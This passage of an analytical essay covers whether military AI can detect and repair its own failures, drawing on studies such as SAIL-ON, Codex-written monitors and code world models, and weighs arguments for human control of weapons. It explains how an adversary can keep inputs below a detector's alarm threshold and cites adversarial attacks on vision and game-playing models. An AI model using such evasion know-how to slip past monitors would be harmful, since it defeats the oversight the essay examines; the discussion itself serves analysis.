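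A vision system can also fail without producing any label. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a story from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The robot detected none of the eight Marines who tried.

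The story of the robot and the cardboard box is second-hand, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do by 2023. It is still useful for thinking about confidence thresholds. A threshold would not have helped, because the robot's output as the box approached was "nobody there", the same as its normal output when nobody is there.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Another way to detect a change is to check whether the world behaves as the software expects. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright:

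1. The software uses its model of the environment to predict the result of its next action.
2. It acts and measures what happens.
3. It calculates the difference between the prediction and the measurement.
4. It compares that difference with the ones that occur in normal conditions. If the difference is too large, it concludes that something has changed.
5. It searches for a change to its model that would explain the new measurements.

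The method detected and corrected for one class of changes very quickly. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues built the same idea into HYDRA, a general design for agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment (*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, 2023).

The fourth step requires a trade-off between detecting a problem quickly and avoiding false alarms. Suppose a drone predicts its position one second ahead, and in normal flight 1% of the predictions are wrong by more than two metres. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of three large ones in a row is one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A rule that waits for three large errors would then raise very few false alarms, but it would take three seconds to respond. In practice, a gust of wind can last three seconds, so large errors come in runs and the false-alarm rate will be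 higher.

Counterbattery radars have compared objects' observed motion with predicted motion for decades. A Firefinder drops any object that does not move as predicted. Its designers treated a mismatch as a sign that the object is not a shell, but it could also mean that the enemy has a new kind of shell and the flight model is out of date. The comparison works only while the radar is tracking the object, so it cannot reveal a rocket motor that burned out before tracking began.

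The software must also be able to observe an outcome. An air-defence battery can detect whether the missile it fired at is still flying. A program that labels drone images gets no such feedback unless somebody checks the target. The Q-53's operators could not tell false targets from real ones on the screen.

### SAIL-ON

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was the largest organised attempt to build software that notices when the rules of its environment change. Ted Senator managed the programme, which grew out of the thought of chess rules changing mid-game. It began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). In TechWell's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Dynamic Environments* (2019), Senator said such a system has to recognise that the world has changed, characterise the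 change, adapt its response, and update its model.

Research teams built agents for several games and simulations, and evaluators changed the rules without saying how or when. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes one of the test environments, gives the programme's two standard measures of detection. One is the percentage of trials in which the agent correctly detects the change. The other is the detection delay, the average number of tasks the agent needs before it reports the change. The best possible delay is one task.

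*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for Monopoly from what was then the latest evaluation. In one game of each 100-game trial, the evaluators changed something, such as the rent for a hotel or the order of the properties, and kept the change for the rest of the trial. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand. This is a strict test. If the change came after 50 games, an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would already have raised one in about 39% of trials.

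The three figures in each cell are for easy, medium and hard versions of the change:

| What the evaluators changed | Leading team detected | Best competitor detected | Leading team's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 80%, 90%, 20% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Kinds of object or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 20%, 20%, 24% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Layout, such as the position of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 3%, 13%, 20% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

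The leading agent was best at detecting changed values, probably because it kept a record of the expected rents, prices and dice odds and could read many of the current ones directly from the game. Its record did not include new kinds of object. Detection was only loosely related to performance. The agent won 76% of its games before any change. It missed two-thirds of the harder layout changes and kept winning, but it won only 29% of games after the hard changes to objects and actions, although it had detected almost half of them.

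Missing a change can lead to much greater losses in a military simulation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation from the US Navy's part of the programme, in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store defended by anti-aircraft missiles. The agent succeeds while the missiles' range stays constant. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down, but the agent does not recognise the change and keeps sending more aircraft, which are also lost.

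Chadwick and colleagues planned to test agents against missile ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres. Their scoring rewards an agent for giving up, with 1 point for a destroyed target, 0.5 for an aborted mission and 0 for a failed one. They also discuss real but harmless changes, such as a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model has a maximum of 50. An agent that stopped for every such difference would be useless.

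SAIL-ON showed that software can detect some changes that its developers did not know about in advance. But Monopoly gives its players exact information, which no battlefield sensor does, and each trial included only one change. The 2021 figures were interim, and later agents probably did better. DARPA's summary page, *SAIL-ON*, marks the programme as complete and gives no results. In 2024, *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, still described detecting unexpected changes as a goal for the field.

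### General-purpose models in 2026

The SAIL-ON agents were mostly built for one environment each, while today's large language models bring broad knowledge to any task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps. They gave seven models computer tasks to complete through typed commands, then secretly changed something the usual solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Every task remained solvable, but on the largest of three test sets, the models' average success fell from 84% to 53%.

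The models usually came across the change, but their main difficulty was working out what it meant. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose the change in 79%, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 55% and more often repeated an approach that had already failed. Describing the change in the instructions recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, and the study used GPT-5.5 to build the tasks and judge the attempts, which may favour that model. Computers also tend to give explicit error messages, such as "permission denied", while a jammed or deceived sensor may show nothing unusual.

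Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied a setup closer to that of a weapon. An AI agent wrote a program to do a task, along with checks to run during the task, and the program then ran without the agent. The researchers changed the environment and counted a failure whenever the program's performance fell below half its original level. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the program and checks, the checks missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in a second arcade game, 64% in managing a simulated online service and 89% in compiling reports from several apps. They caught all eight failures in a survival game.

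One of the Seaquest programs shows how a check can miss a total failure. The player steers a submarine to rescue divers, and the program checked that each diver it reached was added to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half the normal number, missed only 7% to 9% of failures in the two arcade games and the online service. It could not be used for the app reports because the program could not check whether a report was correct.

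Codex could also write much better checks. When the researchers told it that a failed check was the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% for new Seaquest programs and from 95% to zero for the app reports. Checks written by three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the reports. When Codex read unlabelled records afterwards, it recognised the change in all 120 failing Seaquest runs and reported no change in the unchanged runs.

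These results weaken Cummings's 2021 view that machine learning lacks the reasoning needed to deal with the unexpected. They also suggest having a small program run the weapon while a larger model reviews its records. This would work only if the records reached the model in time, which jamming may prevent. The results also come from small samples, and five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures.

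### An enemy who knows the detector

Changes caused by weather are easier to detect than changes caused by an enemy because weather doesn't respond to the detector. Most detectors reduce their measurements to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Fog often shifts the score by a large amount. An enemy who understands the detector can look for an action that achieves their aim while keeping the score below the threshold.

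Deceptive inputs can look ordinary. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a team at MIT altered a model turtle so that a vision algorithm reliably classified it as a rifle. Cummings cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers made an algorithm read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. These attacks aimed to change the label an algorithm assigned, but a detector meant to flag such inputs is also software, and an attacker can use the same approach to stay below its threshold. Monitoring the program's own forecast may not help either. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring attack succeeded.

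A detector that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow changes. Suppose it raises an alarm when a radar signal differs by more than 5% from the previous month's average. An enemy that increases the signal by 4% a month never triggers the alarm, although after a year the signal is 60% above its starting level (1.04¹² ≈ 1.60).

The enemy's choices are limited because a deception must still serve its purpose. A missile still has to reach its target, and a vehicle that hides its heat may still make noise. Detectors that compare independent sensors are therefore harder to fool, since the enemy has to fake several consistent signals. Codex's improved checks on the app reports similarly compared the answers to separate requests.

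None of these experiments measured how well a detector works against someone trying to evade it. Cao and colleagues had most of their changes written by AI sessions that had not seen the programs under test. That is a fair test of accidental change, but an enemy would study the program first. The enemy might also set off the alarm on purpose, to stop a weapon at a moment that helps them or to annoy its crew into switching the detector off.

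### How often a good detector stops the weapon

Even without an enemy's help, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Cao and colleagues built a general monitor that learned the normal range of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs. In Seaquest it caught 95% of failures and raised a false alarm in only 3% of unchanged runs. Suppose a weapon had a detector this good and flew 20,000 missions, and an operating assumption failed in one mission out of 200:

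- missions with a real change: 20,000 ÷ 200 = 100
- real changes detected: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 3% of the other 19,900 = 597
- share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 597) ≈ 14%

The weapon stops 692 times, and about six of every seven stops are unnecessary. The detector has not become worse. Normal missions are so common that 3% of them far exceeds 95% of the rare changed ones. The result depends heavily on how often conditions change:

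| Missions with a real change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 95 | 597 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,900 | 540 | 78% |
| 1 in 3 | 6,333 | 400 | 94% |

The last row matches the earlier example of a weapon whose software is out of date a third of the time. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct in a fast-moving contest, such as that between drones and jammers, than on a quiet border.

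Engineers can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor then misses more real changes. Suppose that changes occur in 100 of 20,000 missions, and that a stricter setting cuts false alarms to 0.3% but detects only 60% of the changes. The weapon then stops about 120 times, and half of the stops are justified, but it continues through 40 missions in which its assumptions are false. Harmless changes add to the unnecessary alarms. In Seaquest, the general monitor also raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

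Whether a weapon should stop after an alarm depends on the consequences of failing and of stopping. The Navy's simulation scores a success as 1, an abort as 0.5 and a failure as 0. If the weapon always succeeds in normal conditions and always fails in changed ones, and 14% of alarms are real, continuing scores 0.86 on average, so the weapon should ignore the alarm. But this scoring gives a missed target and a strike on a hospital the same zero. If every failure were a strike on a hospital and counted as −10, continuing would score 0.86 − 0.14 × 10 = −0.54 on average, and the weapon should stop. Stopping wastes a flight if the system is a reconnaissance drone, but leaves a city undefended if it is an air-defence battery in the middle of an attack.

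## Whether AI can do the updating itself

An alarm can stop a weapon whose assumptions have failed, but somebody or something still has to correct the software. Engineers did that work for the Patriot, the Q-53 and OpenAI Five. By late 2026 AI can take over parts of it, in three quite different ways:

| Route | What changes | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The weapon adjusts its own parameters during a mission | A jammer tries several signals and keeps the one that works | A learning method and a measure of success |
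| Automatic retraining | A computer at a base trains the model on new field data | A drone's software learns what a tank under a metal cage looks like | Labelled examples and a standard for release |
| Rewriting by a general-purpose model | A language model edits the weapon's code | A radar gets a new rule for volleys | The code, a description of the fault and tests |

The fastest way for AI to update a weapon is also the most limited in what it can change. A jammer may find a better signal within seconds, but it can't determine that it needs a new kind of filter. A language model can write the filter, but it needs access to the code and usually a link to the weapon, and the enemy may be jamming that link.

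### Jammers that learn during a mission

Electronic warfare is the contest to detect, jam and deceive radars and radios. Signals can change during a flight, so a fixed threat library is a poor defence. *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, a guide from the manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz, describes transmitters that can switch to new frequencies, pulse intervals or hopping patterns.

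Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture by an engineer who has worked on this equipment for several defence companies, describes systems that go on learning after delivery. Their software repeats a loop within seconds or less:

1. It measures the signals around it and picks out any that it does not recognise.
2. It chooses a response, such as a jamming signal, and predicts the effect.
3. It compares the prediction with what happens.
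4. It revises its estimate of how well that response works and chooses again.

One transmitter may have more than a thousand adjustable settings, so the software can't try every combination. It measures a few and estimates the rest.

A large neural network usually needs many examples of a new signal, and an aircraft may not survive long enough to collect them. Haigh's solution is to train the large network before the mission, freeze it, and retrain only a small final part in flight. Suppose that the frozen network reduces every signal to two numbers. Known missile radars come out near (9, 2) and fishing boats' radars near (2, 8). The aircraft meets a new signal at (8, 7), and a missile launch follows, so the software stores (8, 7) as a new hostile type. The next signal comes out at (8, 6):

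- distance to the new hostile type: 1
- distance to known missile radars: √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1
- distance to fishing boats' radars: √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3

The software labels the signal hostile after a single example, but it could do so only after the launch showed that the earlier signal was dangerous. If the frozen network had placed that signal at (2, 8), where it places the fishing boats, retraining the final part could not have separated the two, and engineers would have had to retrain the whole network.

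Such systems can be demonstrated successfully long before they enter general use. DARPA started a programme called BLADE in 2010, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare*. After flight tests, Lockheed Martin (2016) announced that BLADE could counter advanced radio threats "in minutes, not months". Six years later, F-35s still relied on specialists to add a missing radar to their library.

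The newest flight evidence is a live test by the defence electronics company L3Harris and the software firm Shield AI, announced in July 2026 (L3Harris, 2026). Drones detected and characterised unknown threats, and the software then routed later aircraft around them without human input. The announcement gives no error rates. Designers had prepared rerouting as a response, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the drones altered their own software.

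Other claims have even less public evidence. *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, in Military Embedded Systems, relays DroneShield's statement that it built its RfAI-3 engine to identify drone signals missing from its catalogue. *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”* (吴, 2026), an article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, describes radars that train during combat and adjust their own parameters to counter jamming, but it names no such radar and reports no tests.

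On this evidence, electronic warfare systems can adapt within a repertoire that their designers chose. This lets them handle many of the changes an enemy can make by reprogramming a transmitter, but not the switch to fibre-optic drones.

Air forces have also tried to speed up the older method, in which specialists rewrite the library. In June 2024 Colonel Josh Koslov, commander of the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, said a three-hour update, which he had once called a "moonshot", was within reach (Losey, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, 2024). If an enemy changed its signals every 42 days, three-hour updates would leave aircraft out of date only 0.3% of the time, provided somebody noticed each change at once.

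### Retraining on Ukrainian battlefield data

Software that recognises vehicles in drone video has to keep up with changes in how vehicles look. Russian crews fit tanks with cages, improvised armour and camouflage. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that a model trained on older images may not recognise the modified tanks.

Ukraine has built the best-documented system for dealing with this. In January 2026 its defence technology agency, Brave1, opened a secure site where developers can train models on real images from the war. On 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allied countries and Ukrainian companies millions of drone videos and other battlefield data, as Steckler and Winter-Levy report in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026). Fedorov said the data would be constantly updated, according to ThePrint.

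According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the platform protects the footage by letting developers train on the images without copying them. Developers send in their training code and the code that checks the result, and the training runs on the platform. Ukraine labels each tank, drone or soldier in the images, so a company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones can train on thousands of pictures of Shaheds alone.

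A Ukrainian program called Vezha already searches about 50,000 video streams for targets, and an operator decides whether to attack. UNITED24 Media reports that it identifies thousands of potential targets a month. CEPA quotes the defence ministry as saying that automatic detection helps target more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, which would be about 60,000 a month. The two figures may count different things, and neither measures how many detections were correct or how much retraining helped, so it is hard to say how well Vezha works.

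Computers can automate training almost completely, but automating the labeling carries risk. Suppose a model mistakes caged tanks for sheds, and the system saves its own labels as new training data. The next model then learns from thousands of tanks marked "shed" and makes the same mistake with more confidence. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of this kind of loop, where a system's outputs reinforce its own decisions and nobody checks them against the world. To catch such errors, a person has to check a sample of the objects labeled "shed".

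### From a rulebook to a working program

Retraining leaves the design of the software alone. A general-purpose model could change the design too, and the clearest demonstration comes from games. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind paper from October 2025, had a language model build a game-playing system from a written description:

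1. The model receives the rules in ordinary language and the records of five sample games, which a program has played with random moves.
2. It writes a program in the language Python that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move, and detects when the game is over and who has won. This program is the code world model.
3. Other software turns each move in the sample games into unit tests, which are small automatic checks. A test might supply a position and a move, then compare the program's next position with the recorded one.
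4. When a test fails, the language model receives the error report and rewrites the program. This continues until every test passes or the model has used up its allowance of attempts.
5. In a match, a tree search uses the finished program to look ahead, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns. If the program omits the rule that a full column is closed, it will list seven legal moves where the record shows six. The test fails, and the language model adds the missing rule. For card games, the model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen.

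Lehrach and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the programs, then played them against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The programs matched or beat the model in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games, so those could not have been in any model's training data. In the five games without hidden information, the programs did about as well as a search that used the correct, human-written rules.

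Hand of War, one of the invented card games, was the exception in the main experiment. The failure in gin rummy was different. After 500 attempts, the program still got more than a fifth of its predictions wrong, and it stayed competitive only because Gemini played very badly.

OpenAI Five's engineers had to adapt their program by hand each time the game changed. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a code world model for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, in an average of between four and five automatic attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results are a low estimate of what a language model can now do.

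This ability doesn't require a huge model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop, to write better game programs, though games with hidden information remained difficult for it. A weapon might one day carry a model of that size and use it to rewrite some of its own code without a link to base.

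Both projects began with rules that somebody had written. Lehrach and colleagues fixed each program before play began, so it would not have detected a change in the rules halfway through a match. They mention updating the program during play as a possible next step.

### Passing every test and losing

A program can also pass its unit tests and still be wrong where it matters most. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) studied this with one of DeepMind's invented games, a chess variant on a board of 25 squares. The experiment added a rule that if neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. The new rule decided only 2.5% of games with random moves, but about half of the games between competent players.

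A program without this rule can pass every test if the rule never comes up in the sample games. The chance of that falls as the sample grows:

chance of missing the rule = (1 − 0.025)ⁿ, where n is the number of sample games

| Sample games | Chance that the rule never appears |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

Aguilar Martín first tested a hand-written program that lacked only this rule. It was right about more than 98% of the positions it considered, yet it scored 40.4% against an opponent that had the rule, compared with 49.5% when both sides had it. The language model GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. The nine that passed all their tests scored 34.5%.

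Extra examples did not help the GPT-5.4 models work out the missing rule, even when the samples included positions where it applied. When GPT-5.4-mini was given the full rules in words, it wrote programs that passed every time and played almost as well as the correct one. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules rather than inferring them.

This is the most serious objection to treating code world models as a way to repair weapons, because an enemy will not explain its new methods. But Codex did recognise changes to the submarine game from unlabelled records alone, so the objection is not conclusive. Divers that start to swim away may be easier to spot than a tie-break that applies after 100 moves. A few games are too little evidence to tell how often an enemy's new method will resemble the easier case or the harder one.

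The Q-53 radar shows how the same problem could affect a weapon. If an AI agent had repaired the radar using records of guns that fired one round at a time, the new software could have passed every test and still missed mortar volleys. Volleys might be rare in the records but become common once the enemy learned that they worked.

Tests against a capable opponent are much better at finding such faults. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty program passed a check based on 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. The equivalent for a weapon is to have a team try to defeat each new version before the enemy does.

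### How much work AI agents finish unaided

AI agents can already do a good deal of engineering without help. OpenAI published estimates for its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

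Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A weapon repair is probably more like the second kind of work, since other people have to rely on the result.

A repair also combines several tasks. If a repair has three tasks that each take two to four hours, and the agent has an independent 46% chance of finishing each, it completes all three unaided about 10% of the time (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46). In practice a person would step in where the agent got stuck, and the repair would still take less time than before. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

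These numbers will date quickly, so an estimate of what agents cannot do in November 2026 is a poor guide to what they will be unable to do the following summer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by the evaluation group METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Public evidence about defence software is much thinner. The US military has launched GenAI.mil, which Annett and Giordano present as part of an effort to streamline routine tasks. No published account appears to show a coding agent changing the software of a weapon in service. Agents may well be doing such work in secret, but OpenAI's figures can't show how well they do it. OpenAI's researchers own their code and can repeat a failed experiment at will, whereas a Patriot engineer may have incomplete records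 of a few missiles over Kyiv.

### What an agent needs before it can start

A person or a program first has to notice the change, and the monitors that Codex wrote did this badly in some cases and well in others. The agent then needs data about the failure, however well it can program. Engineers learned of the Patriot's clock error only because Israel had recorded data, and a destroyed drone may leave no record.

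The agent also needs a definition of success. If it is told to make the Q-53 detect more mortar volleys, it could succeed by relaxing the filter for aircraft, which would make the radar useless near an airfield. A limit on false targets would prevent this, but somebody has to decide how many false targets to accept to avoid missing one mortar. That depends on whether the unit will respond to a detection by taking cover or by firing back, since firing at a false target could mean shelling a village.

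The rules of a game determine who has won, so software can learn from the result. Electronic warfare has no such rules, so jamming software has to infer whether it succeeded from the enemy's behaviour, for example from a radar that stops tracking the aircraft. An enemy who understood this could pretend to be jammed, and the software would learn to prefer a signal that does nothing.

### Testing a weapon that has changed itself

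Testers normally approve one version of a program, but a weapon that learns in use may be running a different version an hour later. Haigh therefore argues that they should validate the learning process instead of the finished model. They could expose the system to many unfamiliar signals, let it learn from each, and measure how much data it needs, how fast it learns, and whether it can estimate its own confidence. They would also have to check that it still recognises the old signals. Haigh observes that most existing tools cover a model's development but largely omit what happens after deployment.

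Better programming cannot reduce the minimum number of tests needed to show statistically that a weapon is reliable. Aguilar Martín applies a standard statistical bound to game programs. If n random tests produce no errors, testers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 tests without an error. The Yuma trial of the Q-53 used 1,542 rounds in total, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the error rate was below about one in 500.

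A simulator might run 3,000 tests overnight, but the results apply only to conditions like those it simulates, and enemies look for conditions the simulator leaves out. If the weapon changes itself again, the old results may no longer apply, and a significant change may require a new legal review.

Designers can reduce the burden by restricting what the weapon may change. With Haigh's frozen network, testers can examine the large, fixed part once and then concentrate on the small part that learns. Designers can also put some rules, such as a ban on jamming rescue frequencies, where the learning software cannot change them, and keep the last approved version ready to reload. Each restriction makes the weapon easier to test but less able to cope with surprises.

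### What limits the speed of repair

In some past repairs, other steps took longer than testing. For the Q-53, testing took a month and the corrections took about a year. At Dhahran, delivery took longest. An AI agent that corrected the Patriot's clock on the first day could have saved five days. With the same delivery time, the software would have arrived on 21 February, four days before the Scud hit.

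As programming gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. If an agent could reduce the Q-53's year of corrections to a week, the month of firing would become about four-fifths of the total. Making the agent another ten times faster would save only six days. For an expensive weapon, testing and authorisation will therefore probably soon be the main limits, if they are not already. Published accounts seldom separate the days spent testing from the days spent waiting for a signature, so it is hard to know how much of the delay is useful.

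Small drones are different because units can test new software cheaply at the front, so better programming leads almost directly to faster updates. CEPA puts the innovation cycle there at months or sometimes weeks. Updates that need new parts, such as fibre-optic cables, don't speed up in the same way because AI agents can write only the software.

### An end to dependence, or a move to approval

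There is a good case that dependence on human designers is ending. Language models have written working programs for games they had never seen, and Codex diagnosed changes from raw records. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone doubled in seven months. An AI system also only has to do better than people, who were never very quick at this work, as the Patriot's repairs show.

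The opposing view is that people are moving from writing code to approving it. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority shifts to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation. They say it also spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a result. Their argument concerns decisions in military operations, but it also fits software updates well. If an agent writes the patch, a person still chooses the goal, accepts the tests and is responsible for the release.

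For weapons that can kill many people by mistake, the evidence of late 2026 favours the second view. AI has had its strongest results on tasks with written rules, plentiful data and a quick, reliable way to check results, and an enemy tries to deny all of these. But approving code gives people less control than writing it. An engineer who has spent a month on a filter knows what it assumes, while an official who receives a thousand changed lines and a page of passed tests may know only that the code passed, as the nine programs that went on to lose also did.

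Armed forces that use general-purpose models for repairs will also depend on the companies that train those models. A company's engineers may know nothing about radar, and the company can alter or withdraw its model. A force could then own a weapon's code outright and still be unable to update it quickly.

How much approval makes sense depends on what the software is allowed to change. If a cheap drone's software only selects radio channels, a commander can approve a range of settings in advance and let the software adjust them within that range all day. A Patriot battery that rewrote its own rule for telling missiles from aircraft would need approval for each new version, because one bad version could shoot down an airliner before anyone could restore the old one.

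## The argument from dependence on designers to human control

If people have to repair a weapon whenever an enemy changes the conditions, it seems natural to conclude that people should also control when it fires. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The weapon works only while its operating assumptions hold.
2. War makes those assumptions false.
3. The weapon cannot reliably notice or repair the failure.
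4. People can.
5. So people should control the weapon's use of force.

The argument changes what it means by "people", although each line sounds like common sense. The word first refers to those who can repair a weapon, who are mostly engineers, and then to the soldiers and commanders who would control its fire.

### What the premises establish

The first premise is true by definition, but it doesn't by itself count against machines, because soldiers rely on assumptions too. A sentry who expects attackers to wear uniforms may let through one dressed as a farmer.

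The second premise is true of war in general but may be false of a particular mission. Suppose every assumption a weapon relies on is true at launch, and each day there is a 1% chance that this changes. The chance of a change is about 0.04% during a one-hour mission but 26% over 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). An interceptor that guards a ship for an hour and a drone that searches a town for a month may have equally good software, but the premise is a much stronger reason to supervise the drone than the interceptor.

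The third premise concerns only the weapon itself. Even if it is true, a second machine might notice its failures, such as a language model that reviews the weapon's records. The argument shows a need for people only if no available machine can do this. "Reliably" also needs a standard. A monitor that misses one failure in twenty sounds unacceptable for a weapon, but it may still miss fewer than a tired crew would.

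The argument draws a conclusion about what people should do from premises about what machines and people can do, so it needs the further premise that human control would lead to better results than the alternatives. That premise could be true for some weapons and false for others.

### Engineers and operators

The largest gap is between the fourth line and the fifth, because the two jobs have little in common:

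| | Engineer who repairs the software | Operator in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days to months | Seconds to minutes |
| Information | Records of many failures | What the screen shows during one attack |
| Can change | The code, data or training | Whether this attack goes ahead |
| Most useful knowledge | How the software works | What is happening nearby |

A heart pacemaker also depends on its designers. If its software has a fault, engineers have to find and correct it. That doesn't mean a nurse should approve each pulse it sends. The patient may well need a doctor, but that is because a doctor can spot trouble and change the settings, not because the software needs engineers.

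At Dhahran, a soldier with the power to approve each launch could not have helped, because the Patriot system lost track of the Scud and so produced no launch recommendation. An operator in the loop can stop a wrong attack, but has nothing to approve when the system fails to recommend a necessary one.

A weapon may also need operators when it does not need engineers. Even if its software never needed an update, it could still fire at a launcher beside a school an hour after commanders had forbidden the strike, unless someone intervened.

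Dependence on engineers is a better argument for control before a mission. If engineers need days to correct a weapon's software, commanders have good reason to limit where and how long the weapon operates, and to withdraw it once the software is out of date. These decisions are human control over force, even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires.

### What would close the gap

Operators can be useful without repairing a weapon, but they have to recognise that the situation has changed and act in time. Switching the weapon off requires only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong. Restricting it, such as to targets over the sea, requires some idea of which conditions make it fail. To overrule it about a particular target, the operator needs a better answer than the weapon's.

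A version of the argument without the gap would be narrower:

1. On this kind of mission, one of the weapon's assumptions may fail.
2. No available software would detect the failure in time.
3. An operator would often recognise the change and could act before the weapon did harm.
4. The operator's interventions would prevent more harm than they caused.
5. So an operator should be able to stop or restrict the weapon on this kind of mission.

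The fourth line matters because operators also stop attacks that were sound. Suppose that an assumption fails in 2% of attacks, that the operator stops half of those, and that the operator also stops 5% of the sound attacks by mistake. In 1,000 attacks:

- harmful attacks stopped: 50% of 20 = 10
- sound attacks stopped: 5% of 980 = 49

The operator does more good than harm if allowing one harmful attack is worse than blocking about five sound ones. That is easy to accept for drone strikes in a crowded town, but it may be false for a ship under missile attack, since one missed interception can sink the ship. The rates used here are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments and accident records.

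*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes training specialists for this job, modelled on mahouts, the handlers who controlled elephants in battle. In 266 BC the defenders of the Greek city of Megara covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them among the besiegers' elephants, which fled. The besieging king afterwards kept his elephants with pigs. In 1023 saboteurs in India drugged the water of an army's elephants, which rampaged through the camp. Their mahouts regained enough control to lead them into a forest to recover.

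Keeping the elephants with pigs was a repair that came too late to save the siege. The mahouts of 1023 could not cure their elephants but got them out of the way, which is an operator's job. Feldman and colleagues want "AI operators" to watch for changes in a weapon's behaviour with the help of other software. The comparison is useful, but a failing program can be harder to spot than a panicking elephant. KataGo and the Air Force's target-recognition program both reported high confidence while they were failing, and the helper software will also depend on assumptions.

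Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, go further and expect the two jobs to merge. In an army that relies on AI, they write, a corporal will have to be "a talented hacker, able to reprogram systems in the face of unforeseen problems". Ukraine's drone workshops come close to this, but a Patriot update needs too much testing for a corporal to write one at the battery.

### Hunter and Bowen: war needs a different logic

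Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a much bolder claim in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, one that would make the third premise permanently true. They argue that war requires decisions based on abduction, while machine learning relies on induction. Because one cannot substitute for the other, they argue, more data or computing power will not enable machine learning to make those decisions.

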